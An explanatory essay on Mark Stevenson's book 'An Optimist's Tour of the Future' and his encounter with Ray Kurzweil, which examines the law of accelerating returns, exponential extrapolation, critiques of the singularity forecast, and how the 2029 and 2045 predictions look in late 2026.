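# Mark Stevenson's Meeting with Ray Kurzweil and His Assessment of the Singularity

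## The book, its author and Ray Kurzweil's place in it

*An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011) is a popular science book written as a travelogue. Its author, the British writer and comedian Mark Stevenson, spent about a year visiting scientists, inventors and forecasters to ask what might happen in the coming decades. One of them was Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicts that machine intelligence will transform human life by 2045. This is among the most sweeping forecasts Stevenson had to judge, and it was awkward for him because he wanted to be hopeful without wishful thinking.

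Profile Books published the book in London on 6 January 2011, and Avery published the American edition the following month. Nine translations had appeared by late 2015.

### Stevenson before the book

Stevenson was born in 1971 and grew up in a Staffordshire village. He wanted a career in music, but his father, an accounts clerk, talked him into studying computing and business at Salford, as he later told Metcalf in *Conversations at Scarfes Bar*. He left with a first-class degree and, according to Bookmate's *Mark Stevenson*, went to work as an editor at a think tank for the information technology industry. There he became an expert in prime number cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. A biographical note from the Austrian festival Elevate, written around the time of the book, credits him with several "very heavy, expensive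 books" on that subject and on computer-aided systems engineering.

His consulting work paid for his guitars. He told Metcalf that on some days he talked to heads of security at the European Central Bank in Frankfurt and then flew home to play a gig. His band was briefly successful in Japan, France and, to his surprise, Chile. It broke up in 2004 while recording its second album, and around the same time he lost a corporate job he disliked, "by mutual consent". He turned to stand-up comedy. In Forces of Geek's *A Conversation with Mark Stevenson*, he recalled telling jokes about Einstein to his first audience, thirty hard-drinking East Londoners. By 2011 he was also co-director of Flow Associates, which advises museums, galleries and archives on learning, and ReAgency, which promotes science communication.

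So Stevenson had more training in computing than most travel writers when he met Kurzweil, though none of these biographies mentions any work in artificial intelligence.

Stevenson wrote the book partly for personal reasons. According to The Earthbound Report's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future, by Mark Stevenson* (2011), he had read in a newspaper that he stood a very good chance of living to a hundred, and he wanted to know what those extra years would contain. His other reasons concerned how people talk about technology. He told Forces of Geek about a man at Microsoft who admitted that he didn't understand his own presentation and said he would lose his job if he made it understandable. Stevenson concluded that important new knowledge was failing to reach the people it would affect, including his mother. He also thought that the public story about the future had become fatalistic, a matter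 of limiting damage, and that a society that expected a bad future might bring it about.

Mark Stevenson's book is advocacy as well as reporting. A neighbour who was a literary agent encouraged him to write at length, and he modelled the book on the comic, companionable travel writing of Bill Bryson and Michael Palin.

### How the book works

Stevenson began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He went there to discuss transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing. He told Forces of Geek that he chose the subject because the debate was "a car-crash of science, technology, ethics and social policy", and he wanted to disorientate himself so that he would have to untangle it all. This led him to researchers in genetics, synthetic biology, robotics, artificial intelligence,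 nanotechnology and computer networks, several of them at Harvard, MIT and Cornell.

Lewis (2011), in *The optimism of Mark Stevenson* in the New Statesman, quotes Stevenson's tally of the trip: over 60,000 miles, four continents, more than 30 "geniuses", four robots and two terrible conversations with computers. The "geniuses" included Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who thinks people could live to a thousand, and Klaus Lackner, who had designed a machine to scrub carbon dioxide from the air. The Earthbound Report's reviewer adds the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, the geneticist George Church, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conferences. Doctorow (2011), in *An Optimist's Tour of the Future*, names Bostrom and Eric Drexler, the theorist who made nanotechnology famous.

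The American edition has sixteen chapters in four parts, called Man, Machine, Mother Earth and Me. (A reviewer of the British paperback gives the last part as "re-boot".) Most of the chapter titles read like scraps of conversation, such as "My lab should not be trusted" and "Like explaining Shakespeare to a dog". Bryan Walker summarizes the four parts in a review on the environmental site CleanTechies. The first covers long life and biotechnology. The second starts with robots and artificial intelligence, then moves on to nanotechnology, commercial spaceflight and the internet. The third is about climate and energy. It starts with the climate scientist Wally Broecker, then covers a factory that prints solar cells, two small companies in New Zealand and drought-proof Australian farms, and ends in the Maldives, where Stevenson watched the cabinet hold a meeting under water. In the last part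 he tries to make sense of it all.

Morris, in *An Optimist's Tour of the Future by Mark Stevenson*, calls the chapters semi-self-contained essays and praises their short biographies of the interviewees. Stevenson usually presents an idea through someone who has staked a career on it, describes that person, and gives his own verdict in asides or later reflection. Readers can therefore easily mistake a summary of an interview for Stevenson's opinion.

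### Kurzweil's appearance

Kurzweil made his name and fortune as an inventor, with electronic keyboards and machines that read print aloud to blind people. He later became better known for his forecasts. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, reported for Fortune that Kurzweil expected brain-enhancing robots the size of cells to circulate in the human bloodstream within a couple of decades, and that Bill Gates had twice had him to dinner to hear about the future of technology. The headline reflects fairly well how divided opinion about him was in the years before Stevenson's book.

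The singularity is the idea most closely associated with Kurzweil. In the questions and answers that accompany his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes it as the time when self-improving machine intelligence makes change too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and he sets the date at 2045. It presupposes superhuman AI, meaning AI that exceeds the best human performance across most intellectual tasks. Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines, which is where his forecast overlaps with transhumanism. The two ideas are separable, however. De Grey's hopes for a thousand-year life rest on biology and don't require thinking machines, and someone could expect superhuman AI without expecting to merge with it.

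Two accounts from the time of publication mention Kurzweil's appearance in Stevenson's book. Kelly (2011), in *Book Review of An Optimist's Tour of the Future*, written for the Scotsman, lists the fields that Stevenson covers and describes him as "ending up with the most famous futurologist, Ray Kurzweil". Lewis includes Kurzweil among the people whose stories the book tells, calls him controversial, and summarises his view that humans will soon merge with technology and become a new species. Neither writer says where or when the meeting took place or reports any questions or answers from it, and Stevenson does not bring it up in his interviews with Forces of Geek and the review site Bookbag. The reviews and interviews therefore do not show how the conversation went or how Stevenson portrays Kurzweil as a person.

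The rest of this account draws on the book's own text only for the chapter titles and a few sentences that the publisher or Stevenson has quoted. One of these, in the synopsis that the bookseller Powell's prints, states the premise of the journey: "The future is an unknown territory—and there isn't a guidebook." Descriptions of the chapters' arguments come from reviewers. Stevenson's statements about his aims and his own fairness come from interviews he gave to promote the book.

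The Kurzweil interview is probably in the last part of the book, though the exact chapter is uncertain. Kelly's phrase "ending up with" suggests this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because his list of fields does not follow the book's order elsewhere. He puts nanotechnology before artificial intelligence, and Stevenson does the reverse. The subject of the closing chapters is better evidence. According to Walker at CleanTechies, Stevenson reflects there on the exponential growth of information technology, nanotechnology and biotechnology, which he finds so fast that their future is almost impossible to foresee, and he resolves to "embrace the exponential". The Marginalian's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011) similarly mentions a set of "mental reboots", one of which would stop readers from thinking about the future in straight lines. Kurzweil made the same complaint at around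 that date in Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, saying that "our intuition about the future is linear" while information technology grows exponentially.

The close resemblance makes Kurzweil a natural interviewee for those chapters. It does not show that Stevenson took the idea from him, since many people in computing talked this way in 2011, and Walker never mentions Kurzweil.

If Kurzweil appears in the last part of the book, readers meet him after the long section on climate and two parts after the robots and AI researchers. In those earlier chapters, by CleanTechies' account, Stevenson gives reasons why people are likely to remain the most intelligent machines on the planet, though Walker does not list them. That view is surprising in a book that also shows enthusiasm for exponentials, and Kurzweil would certainly dispute it.

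Kurzweil's own organisation, the Kurzweil Library, listed the book under "good books" on 7 January, the day after publication. Its page, *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011), used the publisher's blurb as the description, and the site had already posted a summary of Kelly's review. This suggests that nobody there took offence at the portrait, though they may not have read it yet.

### The argument over Stevenson's method

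Reviewers mostly liked the book but disagreed about whether Stevenson had pushed his interviewees hard enough. That is also the main question about his interview with Kurzweil, which presumably lasted about an hour.

The reviewer for Chemistry World wrote that Stevenson "never meets an idea with scepticism". According to the reviewer, Stevenson prefers to visit the theorist or engineer, get their point of view and then add some jokes, which the reviewer found refreshing after too many science books heavy on facts and light on theories. The remark cannot be literally true, because the same reviewer also mentions Stevenson's warnings that people will misuse technology. Walker, who opened the book dreading praise of thousand-year lifespans, was relieved to find Stevenson sharing his doubts within a few pages. Jon Turney, in the Guardian, called the book "a measured effort to take stock of the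 reasons for hope".

A narrower version of the remark may well hold. For each of the boldest ideas, Stevenson went to a leading believer: de Grey for long life, Drexler for nanotechnology and Kurzweil for the singularity. The reviewers don't discuss whether he then took their claims to a qualified opponent, though that matters more than his tone.

When Bookbag asked Stevenson whether he would sign up for eternal life, he quoted a passage from his book. He had written that the idea of a rejuvenated body was "very attractive", but he worried that what was good for him might be bad for humankind as a whole. He added that the question could become a real one in the coming years, and that world population looked set to peak at around nine billion and then fall, so longer lives might crowd the planet less than people fear. Stevenson is sceptical about whether anyone should want eternal life, but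 fairly relaxed about whether it is possible. A reader who took the same attitude to the singularity would ask what it would do to us without questioning the date, which is the part of Kurzweil's claim that most needs checking.

Other reviewers disliked the comedy. Kelly complained of "inappropriate, wise-cracking levity throughout", and Marek Kohn of the Financial Times felt that trivialities got in the way of the important details. Profile Books' *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* still quotes praise from both papers, the Scotsman on a "rollicking roller-coaster ride" and the Financial Times on "charismatic technologies and their prophets". Stevenson's defence, as he told Metcalf, is that people laugh most at what is truest and can't deny something once they have laughed at it. This seems to overstate what laughter shows, since Lewis's line about her Xbox is funny but doesn't change how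 likely Kurzweil's forecast is.

Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner on technology policy, enjoyed the jokes but objected that the book presumed technology would inevitably triumph over social ills. He thought societies have often had the tools to solve a problem and failed for centuries to use them. In his reading, Stevenson offers only two positions, that technology can't solve our problems and that it will. Doctorow holds a third, that it can if people fight to keep it free and open. The reviewer at The Earthbound Report had a similar worry about the chapter on transhumanism, because culture and politics decide which technologies people get to use. The reviewer cited the American dispute over stem cells and the British one over genetically modified food.

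Some months earlier, Stevenson had rejected the position that Doctorow ascribes to him. "I'm not saying the future will be better, I'm saying it could be," he told Bookbag, adding that people would have to fight for it. That is nearly Doctorow's own view. Perhaps the book conveys it less clearly than Stevenson did in conversation, or perhaps Doctorow read too much into the title. Stevenson complained in the same interview that readers took whatever they wanted from the book. Some reviewers accused him of taking too rosy a view, while others dwelt on the disasters and on his doubts about purely technical fixes. He thought the book "walks straight down the middle". Years later he was calling himself "possibilistic" rather than optimistic.

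Stevenson's description of himself as balanced is weak evidence that he is, but he does differ from Kurzweil in saying what "could" happen rather than what "will". Almost no outcome could disprove the claim that the future could be good. Kurzweil's prediction is easier to test because he has named a year.

Stevenson's other defence has the same gap. He told Forces of Geek that wishful thinkers were even less use than cynics because they mix denial and hope into apathy, and he insisted that his book was different: "Nothing in it is made up, or hoped for". He said it was all happening already. That is a good answer for the solar cells, because he had visited the factory that prints them, but not for the singularity. In 2011 Kurzweil's predicted singularity was still thirty-four years off, and he could support it only by arguing from the pace of technology so far.

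## The law of accelerating returns and the problem of extrapolation

Kurzweil calls his argument from the pace of technology the law of accelerating returns. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he recalls gathering data on information technologies during the 1990s and developing the law to explain why technology, like evolution in general, progresses exponentially. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each equal period, such as doubling it every year. Kurzweil forecasts by extrapolation, extending a past trend into the future on the assumption that its causes persist. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, he treats the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. A trend can't prove that by itself, so his argument depends heavily on the causes he gives for it.

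### Kurzweil's premises

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the argument at length. It has four main premises:

1. Price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, has grown exponentially for about a century. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.
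2. When one hardware technology reaches its limit, another takes over. He counts five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.
3. Better tools speed up the making of better tools. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work again.
4. The pattern extends to biology and to any other field that becomes an information technology.

Moore's law, the best-known trend of this kind, covers only integrated circuits. As Kurzweil explained it, engineers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months and the circuits also ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled every two years, or doubled every year. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and the wider trend to continue.

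Kurzweil is so confident because he sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He estimates that the first cells took billions of years to develop, the main animal body plans tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand, and the World Wide Web less than ten. He therefore sees faster computers as the latest example of an acceleration that has been going on since life began.

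### How much depends on the doubling time

The formula for steady exponential growth is

P(t) = P0 × 2^(t/d)

where P0 is the starting amount, t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time. Because d sits in the exponent, a modest change in it makes an enormous difference after a few decades.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 25 years | Growth in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 10 | about 1,000-fold |
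| 18 months | 16.7 | about 100,000-fold |
| 12 months | 25 | about 34 million-fold |
| 10 months | 30 | about a billion-fold |

Kurzweil told the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity (2006) that information technology was doubling in power every year and would grow a billionfold in 25 years. These claims don't match, because doubling every year for 25 years falls short of a billion by a factor of about thirty. He may have been assuming that the doubling time would keep shrinking, as it does in his chart.

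It is hard to tell from the historical data whether the doubling time was shrinking. *Terrifying beauty of exponential* (2005), a blog post, describes a graph in which computing per dollar doubles about every 18 months from 1900 onwards. The doubling time across Kurzweil's three periods averages about 19 months if yearly doubling began in 1966. The two accounts nearly agree about the twentieth century, but projecting them forward 25 years, one at 18 months and the other at 12, gives results that differ more than 300-fold.

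Later figures point to a slower rate than either. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) compared 470 graphics processors (the type of chip that runs most AI) released between 2006 and 2021. Calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or about every two years for the processors AI researchers typically used. This is partly because the speed of individual circuits, half of Kurzweil's explanation for yearly doubling, largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s.

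The computation used to train AI grew much faster than price-performance. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the computation used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since around 2010. At that rate, it grows about a millionfold in ten years, while price-performance that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. Most of the rest must have come from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil can fairly reply that he predicted this, since he says that success attracts resources. But spending more is different from getting more for the same money, and the size of the economy prevents budgets from doubling every few months for long.

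### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most striking number, 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, uses a different quantity. Here he is measuring the overall rate of technical change, which he thinks doubles about every decade. In a talk from July 2000, Kurzweil (2001), in *The Human Machine Merger*, counted the next ten years as equal to 20 at the rate of that time, and the ten after that as equal to 40. Continuing to the end of the century gives

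20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320 + 640 + 1,280 + 2,560 + 5,120 + 10,240 = 20,460 years.

Half the total comes from the last decade. The Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity*, a summary of another Kurzweil talk, has the same pattern, with 10,000 years of change in the first 90 years and 20,000 in the full 100. The total therefore depends heavily on the trend continuing into the 2090s, the decade of the century that people in 2000 knew least about.

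The total also depends on how one counts. Kurzweil applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Using the rate at the start of each decade gives 10,230 years of progress, and letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800. But the doubling time matters much more. If the rate doubles every 20 years, the century contains five periods, which by his method count as 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 years. The total is then 1,240 years, which would still be extraordinary for one century but is far less than Kurzweil describes.

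Nobody can directly measure years of progress. In the talk, Kurzweil relied partly on how long inventions took to reach a quarter of the American population, from electricity and the telephone to the internet. This shows that people take up new products faster than they used to, but it is weak evidence of how much each product changed their lives. He also plotted milestones in evolution and technology, and told critics of his dates that the plot looks much the same if a step took 40 million years instead of 10 million. He is right that such errors in dating matter little. The choice of milestones is a bigger worry, because people know recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, so a list drawn up in 2000 will tend to include too many recent milestones.

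The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, tries to show that the reasoning ends in absurdity. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the achievements of the twentieth century would have taken twenty years at the rate of progress in 2000. He then assumes that the next doublings take fourteen years and then seven, and keeps halving the interval. After fifteen steps, about 27 years later, his calculation fits all the technological change of the twentieth century into roughly eight hours.

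Bess reaches that point too quickly. If the rate doubles once a decade, getting there takes about 144 years, and Kurzweil's essay says that growth rates remain finite. Still, Kurzweil invites the objection by adding that the acceleration is itself growing exponentially. Laboratories would have to run experiments, and factories make products, at unprecedented speeds.

### S-curves and their successors

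Most growth in the physical world follows an S-curve. It starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a limit. In the simplest version, the growth rate is the original exponential rate multiplied by the share of the limit still unused. A technology that has reached 1 per cent of its limit is therefore still growing at 99 per cent of the exponential rate. The two curves look the same on a graph for a long time, which makes the slowdown hard to predict from early data.

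Solar power is a good test case. According to Fortune's *Ray Kurzweil Solar Will Dominate Energy Within 12 Years* (2016), Kurzweil argued that solar had 2 per cent of the market and was doubling its share every two years, so it should reach 100 per cent in twelve years. Fortune pointed out that six doublings of 2 per cent come to 128 per cent, so the growth had to slow before then. Ember's *Global Electricity Review* (2025) put solar at about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Kurzweil's doubling would have produced 32 per cent by that year, while the straight-line forecast that Fortune contrasted with his, half a percentage point a year, would have produced 6 per cent.

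Linear extrapolation can also mislead. Resilience's *The Solar Transition* says policymakers made expensive mistakes because they didn't expect the cost of solar to fall exponentially, but it also maintains that the price-performance of every successful technology follows an S-curve. Both points can be true, because an exponential may describe the next few years well but the next thirty badly.

Kurzweil usually calls the objection that exponential growth must run out "rabbits in Australia". The rabbits multiply exponentially until they have eaten the foliage. He agrees that each computing technology behaves like this, but says that a new one then takes over, so that successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until any smaller tube would have lost its vacuum, but by then they had transistors, which work completely differently. In a passage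 that a quotation site prints as *Law of Accelerating Returns*, he predicts that another technology will take over from Moore's law "without missing a beat".

This is a serious reply, and it answers the crude version of the objection, because progress in computing can continue after Moore's law ends. But it does not prove that a successor technology will always exist, arrive on time, and improve as quickly as the last one. A series of S-curves adds up to a steady exponential only if the steps are regular. If a successor comes ten years late or offers a smaller gain, the forecast fails even though computers keep improving. The evidence for a law is also weak, since it consists of five examples chosen in hindsight.

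In the 2000 talk Kurzweil said the sixth technology would obviously be three-dimensional computing, and his favourite candidate was circuitry made from carbon nanotubes. More than 25 years later, the chips that train AI are still silicon integrated circuits. Manufacturers do stack memory in layers, so he was partly right about the third dimension, but stacking has so far extended the fifth technology instead of replacing it. He had also estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain, and by 2006 he was telling ACM Ubiquity it would be 100 million times. Either number leaves plenty of room for growth, but even if physics permits such a device, no one may find a way to build it in time and at the right price.

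Kurzweil also defends the overall trend by comparing technology to a gas. He told the magazine that nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the gas as a whole obeys reliable laws, and that technology is likewise predictable in total even though individual projects are not. The comparison seems weak because a gas contains an immense number of molecules whose random movements cancel out, while advanced computing depends on a fairly small number of companies that share suppliers and customers and can all run into the same obstacle at once.

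A contributor to the forum LessWrong, in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, suspected that Kurzweil had cherry-picked technologies that fit his law. Another reader thought this criticism was useless without specific cases and asked for three. Someone in the same discussion offered transport, where decades of very rapid progress were followed by four decades with no meaningful improvement and even some decline in the top speeds of aircraft. Kurzweil could answer that a jet is not an information technology. That answer protects the law but narrows its scope, and it leaves open which parts of life will become information technologies.

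### From computing to medicine

Kurzweil's best example is genetics. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he recalls that halfway through the Human Genome Project, researchers had collected only 1 per cent of the genome. They were on schedule because the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1 per cent into more than 100. The exponential forecast was right, while people who had extended the early pace in a straight line had expected the work to take centuries.

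Health has not improved as fast as genome sequencing. In the 2000 talk, Kurzweil said that human life expectancy was rising by about 150 days a year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Over the following decade it rose by about two years in the United States and roughly four worldwide. Reading a genome is largely an information problem, so cheap computing helps greatly. Using the result to lengthen lives requires finding treatments that work in bodies, testing them on patients for years, and paying for them, and none of these steps speeds up at the same rate as computer chips. Political obstacles of the kind The Earthbound Report had in mind, such as disputes over stem cells, add to the difficulty.

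### Stevenson on linear and exponential thinking

The science writer Matt Ridley reviewed Stevenson's book in his Wall Street Journal column the week it came out in America. He reports that Stevenson came to see his own thinking as "in thrall to a world that is passing", and that the first bad habit he identified was linear thinking about the future, which he overcame with Kurzweil's help. The mental reboot that The Marginalian mentions therefore seems to come at least partly from Kurzweil, and Ridley's review gives the clearest account of what Kurzweil contributes to the book.

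In the ACM Ubiquity interview, Kurzweil illustrates linear thinking with a scientist who took 18 months to model one channel in a brain cell, multiplied that time by the number of channels left, and concluded that the job would take a century. The scientist had assumed that his tools would never improve. One can accept that this is a mistake without accepting the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil's argument requires exponential growth to continue for decades, at a known rate, across many fields, but Stevenson can give up linear thinking if he believes only that some technologies grow exponentially for a while and can therefore surprise people.

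Stevenson certainly holds the weaker belief, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson from it to Kurzweil's. According to Walker, Stevenson concludes that it is almost impossible to predict what lies beyond such fast growth, whereas Kurzweil told the magazine in 2006 that he could give a reliable figure for the cost of computing in 2010.

Stevenson is closer to Kurzweil on the causes of progress. He told Bookbag that technology "will, and does, arise as a natural consequence of itself", adding that he took technological advances as a given and that wisdom must keep pace with them. Ridley quotes a passage from the book that describes evolving "through culture and technology" as what humans do best. Both remarks resemble Kurzweil's view of technology as evolution by other means, but neither includes a doubling time. Stevenson told Forces of Geek that petrol made from captured carbon dioxide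 would take "a couple of technology generations" to become cheaper than fossil fuel. He was sure it would happen but named no year. He also stressed that many trends would collide and interact, which makes it risky to extrapolate any one of them alone.

Stevenson does not question in either interview whether exponential trends will last. He comes closest in the slides for a later talk, *The future and what to do about it*, from about 2017 and apparently for a finance audience. The slides make a simple case against linear thinking by showing a series of forecasts of 10 to 16 per cent growth beside actual growth of 100 per cent each time. They also give predictions with dates, including that by 2030 manufacturers will make 70 per cent fewer cars and trucks each year. But another slide reads "Past performance is not an indicator of future outcomes". He seems to mean this as a warning to established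 businesses, but it applies equally to extrapolating from a chart of 49 computers.

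## The predicted singularity and its dates

Kurzweil expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to occur in 2045, by which time he expects people to have merged with machine intelligence far greater than their own. The two forecasts are easy to confuse, but the first could come true without the second.

Stevenson could have known both dates, because Kurzweil had published them years before Stevenson's book appeared. In the questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that the hardware and software to recreate human intelligence would exist "by the end of the 2020s", and called this stage "just the precursor". He predicted that machines would then redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, until the intelligence created in 2045 was a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Tiny robots in the brain would connect people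 to the machines, and by the 2030s the nonbiological part of human intelligence would predominate. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates.

Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on the earlier forecast, that an AI will be able to pass as human by 2029, with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. The bet uses a version of the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the computer from the people. A bet on 2045 would be harder to settle, because many people already feel that technology changes too fast for them to follow.

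### From cheap computers to the singularity

Kurzweil's argument has four steps. Computers become powerful enough to match a brain, programmers develop software that makes as good use of that power as a brain does, the resulting machines improve their own design, and the improvement continues.

For the hardware, he estimated that 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second would match the function of every region of the brain, though he noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2020. The first prediction was very good, since Japan's K computer got there in late 2011. The second was too optimistic. In 2020 Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $700 graphics card, performed about 30 trillion standard calculations per second. That is roughly 43 trillion per $1,000, more than 200 times short of his main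 estimate and less than half of the lowest one. (The card was several times faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI can use.)

Nobody knows how much computation a mind needs, so any such target is uncertain. The estimate could be much too low if the chemistry inside brain cells matters, or much too high if a machine can do the same job more simply. A hundredfold underestimate would delay the predicted date by less than seven years if computing per dollar doubles every year, but by more than sixteen years at the slower rate of recent graphics processors.

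The best-known objection to the software step appeared in October 2011, nine months after Stevenson's book. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's timetable would require a massive acceleration in brain science. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch, and they didn't expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

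Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more". They also compared the problem to simulating a bird in flight, an analogy that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together.

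Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, plainly annoyed that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, apparently without reading it, and had cited only the 2001 essay. He said he had written the book to answer exactly these criticisms about software and the complexity of the brain. He answered in part that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling about every year, and that researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen brain regions. He also argued that the genome contains far too little information to specify every connection in the brain separately, so the underlying design must be much simpler and more repetitive than the finished organ.

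In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) defended Kurzweil differently, arguing that engineers could scan and simulate a brain without understanding it.

AI developers ended up training large artificial neural networks on enormous quantities of text, without first understanding or scanning the brain. The basic units of these networks are only loosely modelled on brain cells. The network predicts the next word in a vast number of examples, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Developers then train it further on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where they can check the answers. Text was cheaper and more plentiful than detailed recordings of working brains, and it already contained the results of a great deal of human thought.

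Neuroscience advanced much more slowly. Kurzweil had called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Allen and Greaves were right about the pace of neuroscience, but they overestimated how much AI depended on it. Kurzweil was too hopeful about neuroscience, though he had presented it as a way to "expand the toolkit" of AI, not as a plan to copy one person's brain. His point about the genome has held up better, because the new systems also combine a fairly compact design with extensive learning.

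At the third step, machines as capable as people start to improve AI. Thousands of capable people already do this full time, so adding one more would seem to matter little. Kurzweil answers that machines work at electronic speed and can instantly share what they learn, so one artificial researcher would become the equivalent of a very large staff. This is persuasive about thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, and a larger staff would still have to share the available computers.

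Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, doubts that the improvement would continue. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Imagine a team that builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can do twice as much design work, but because of the square, its successor is only √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 41 per cent. The next gain is 19 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking. Together they come to

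2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2.

The AI doubles its intelligence once, over many generations, and then almost stops improving. If difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last, and the process would not slow down.

Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and intelligence has no agreed unit of measurement. Naam's calculation also leaves out better hardware, which Kurzweil would certainly include. If hardware kept improving, intelligence in this model would eventually grow only as fast as the hardware, so AI would keep getting better but there would be no explosion. The fourth step therefore needs its own evidence, even if the first three succeed.

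### How the forecasts look in late 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that the popular version of the Turing test had gone "whooshing by", with surprisingly little effect on daily life. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor sets a stricter test, in which three judges each interview the computer for two hours. His forecast is broader than the bet, because he said machines would match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence", which covers much more than conversation.

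The work that AI companies delegate to their own systems is a better guide to the range of tasks AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps, finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which notes that the mix of tasks had changed. Some of the gain may therefore come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the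 code that runs finished models for users.

The same systems still make odd mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The researchers started from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, so these figures probably overstate how often the models fail at everyday tasks.

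Even small error rates matter in long jobs. An agent that gets each of twenty independent steps right 97 per cent of the time will complete all twenty only about 54 per cent of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company data with forecasts based on benchmarks. One extrapolation implied that the best AI could complete tasks that take a human 26.7 hours with 80 per cent success. The figure from OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The 80 per cent threshold is demanding, since OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of some much longer tasks, but an employer would probably want at least 80 per cent from a person.

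These results make 2029 much more credible than it looked in 2011. A single AI system can now converse, write software and do part of a researcher's job. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a famous conjecture that bears on prime numbers. Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the result with independent computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Most of the remaining weaknesses are in reliability, vision and long projects, and developers have about three years left to reduce them. They may not manage it, because a success rate of 46 per cent can double at most once more and the last failures are often the hardest to remove. People's acceptance that Kurzweil was right will also depend on whether they judge AI by its best work or its worst.

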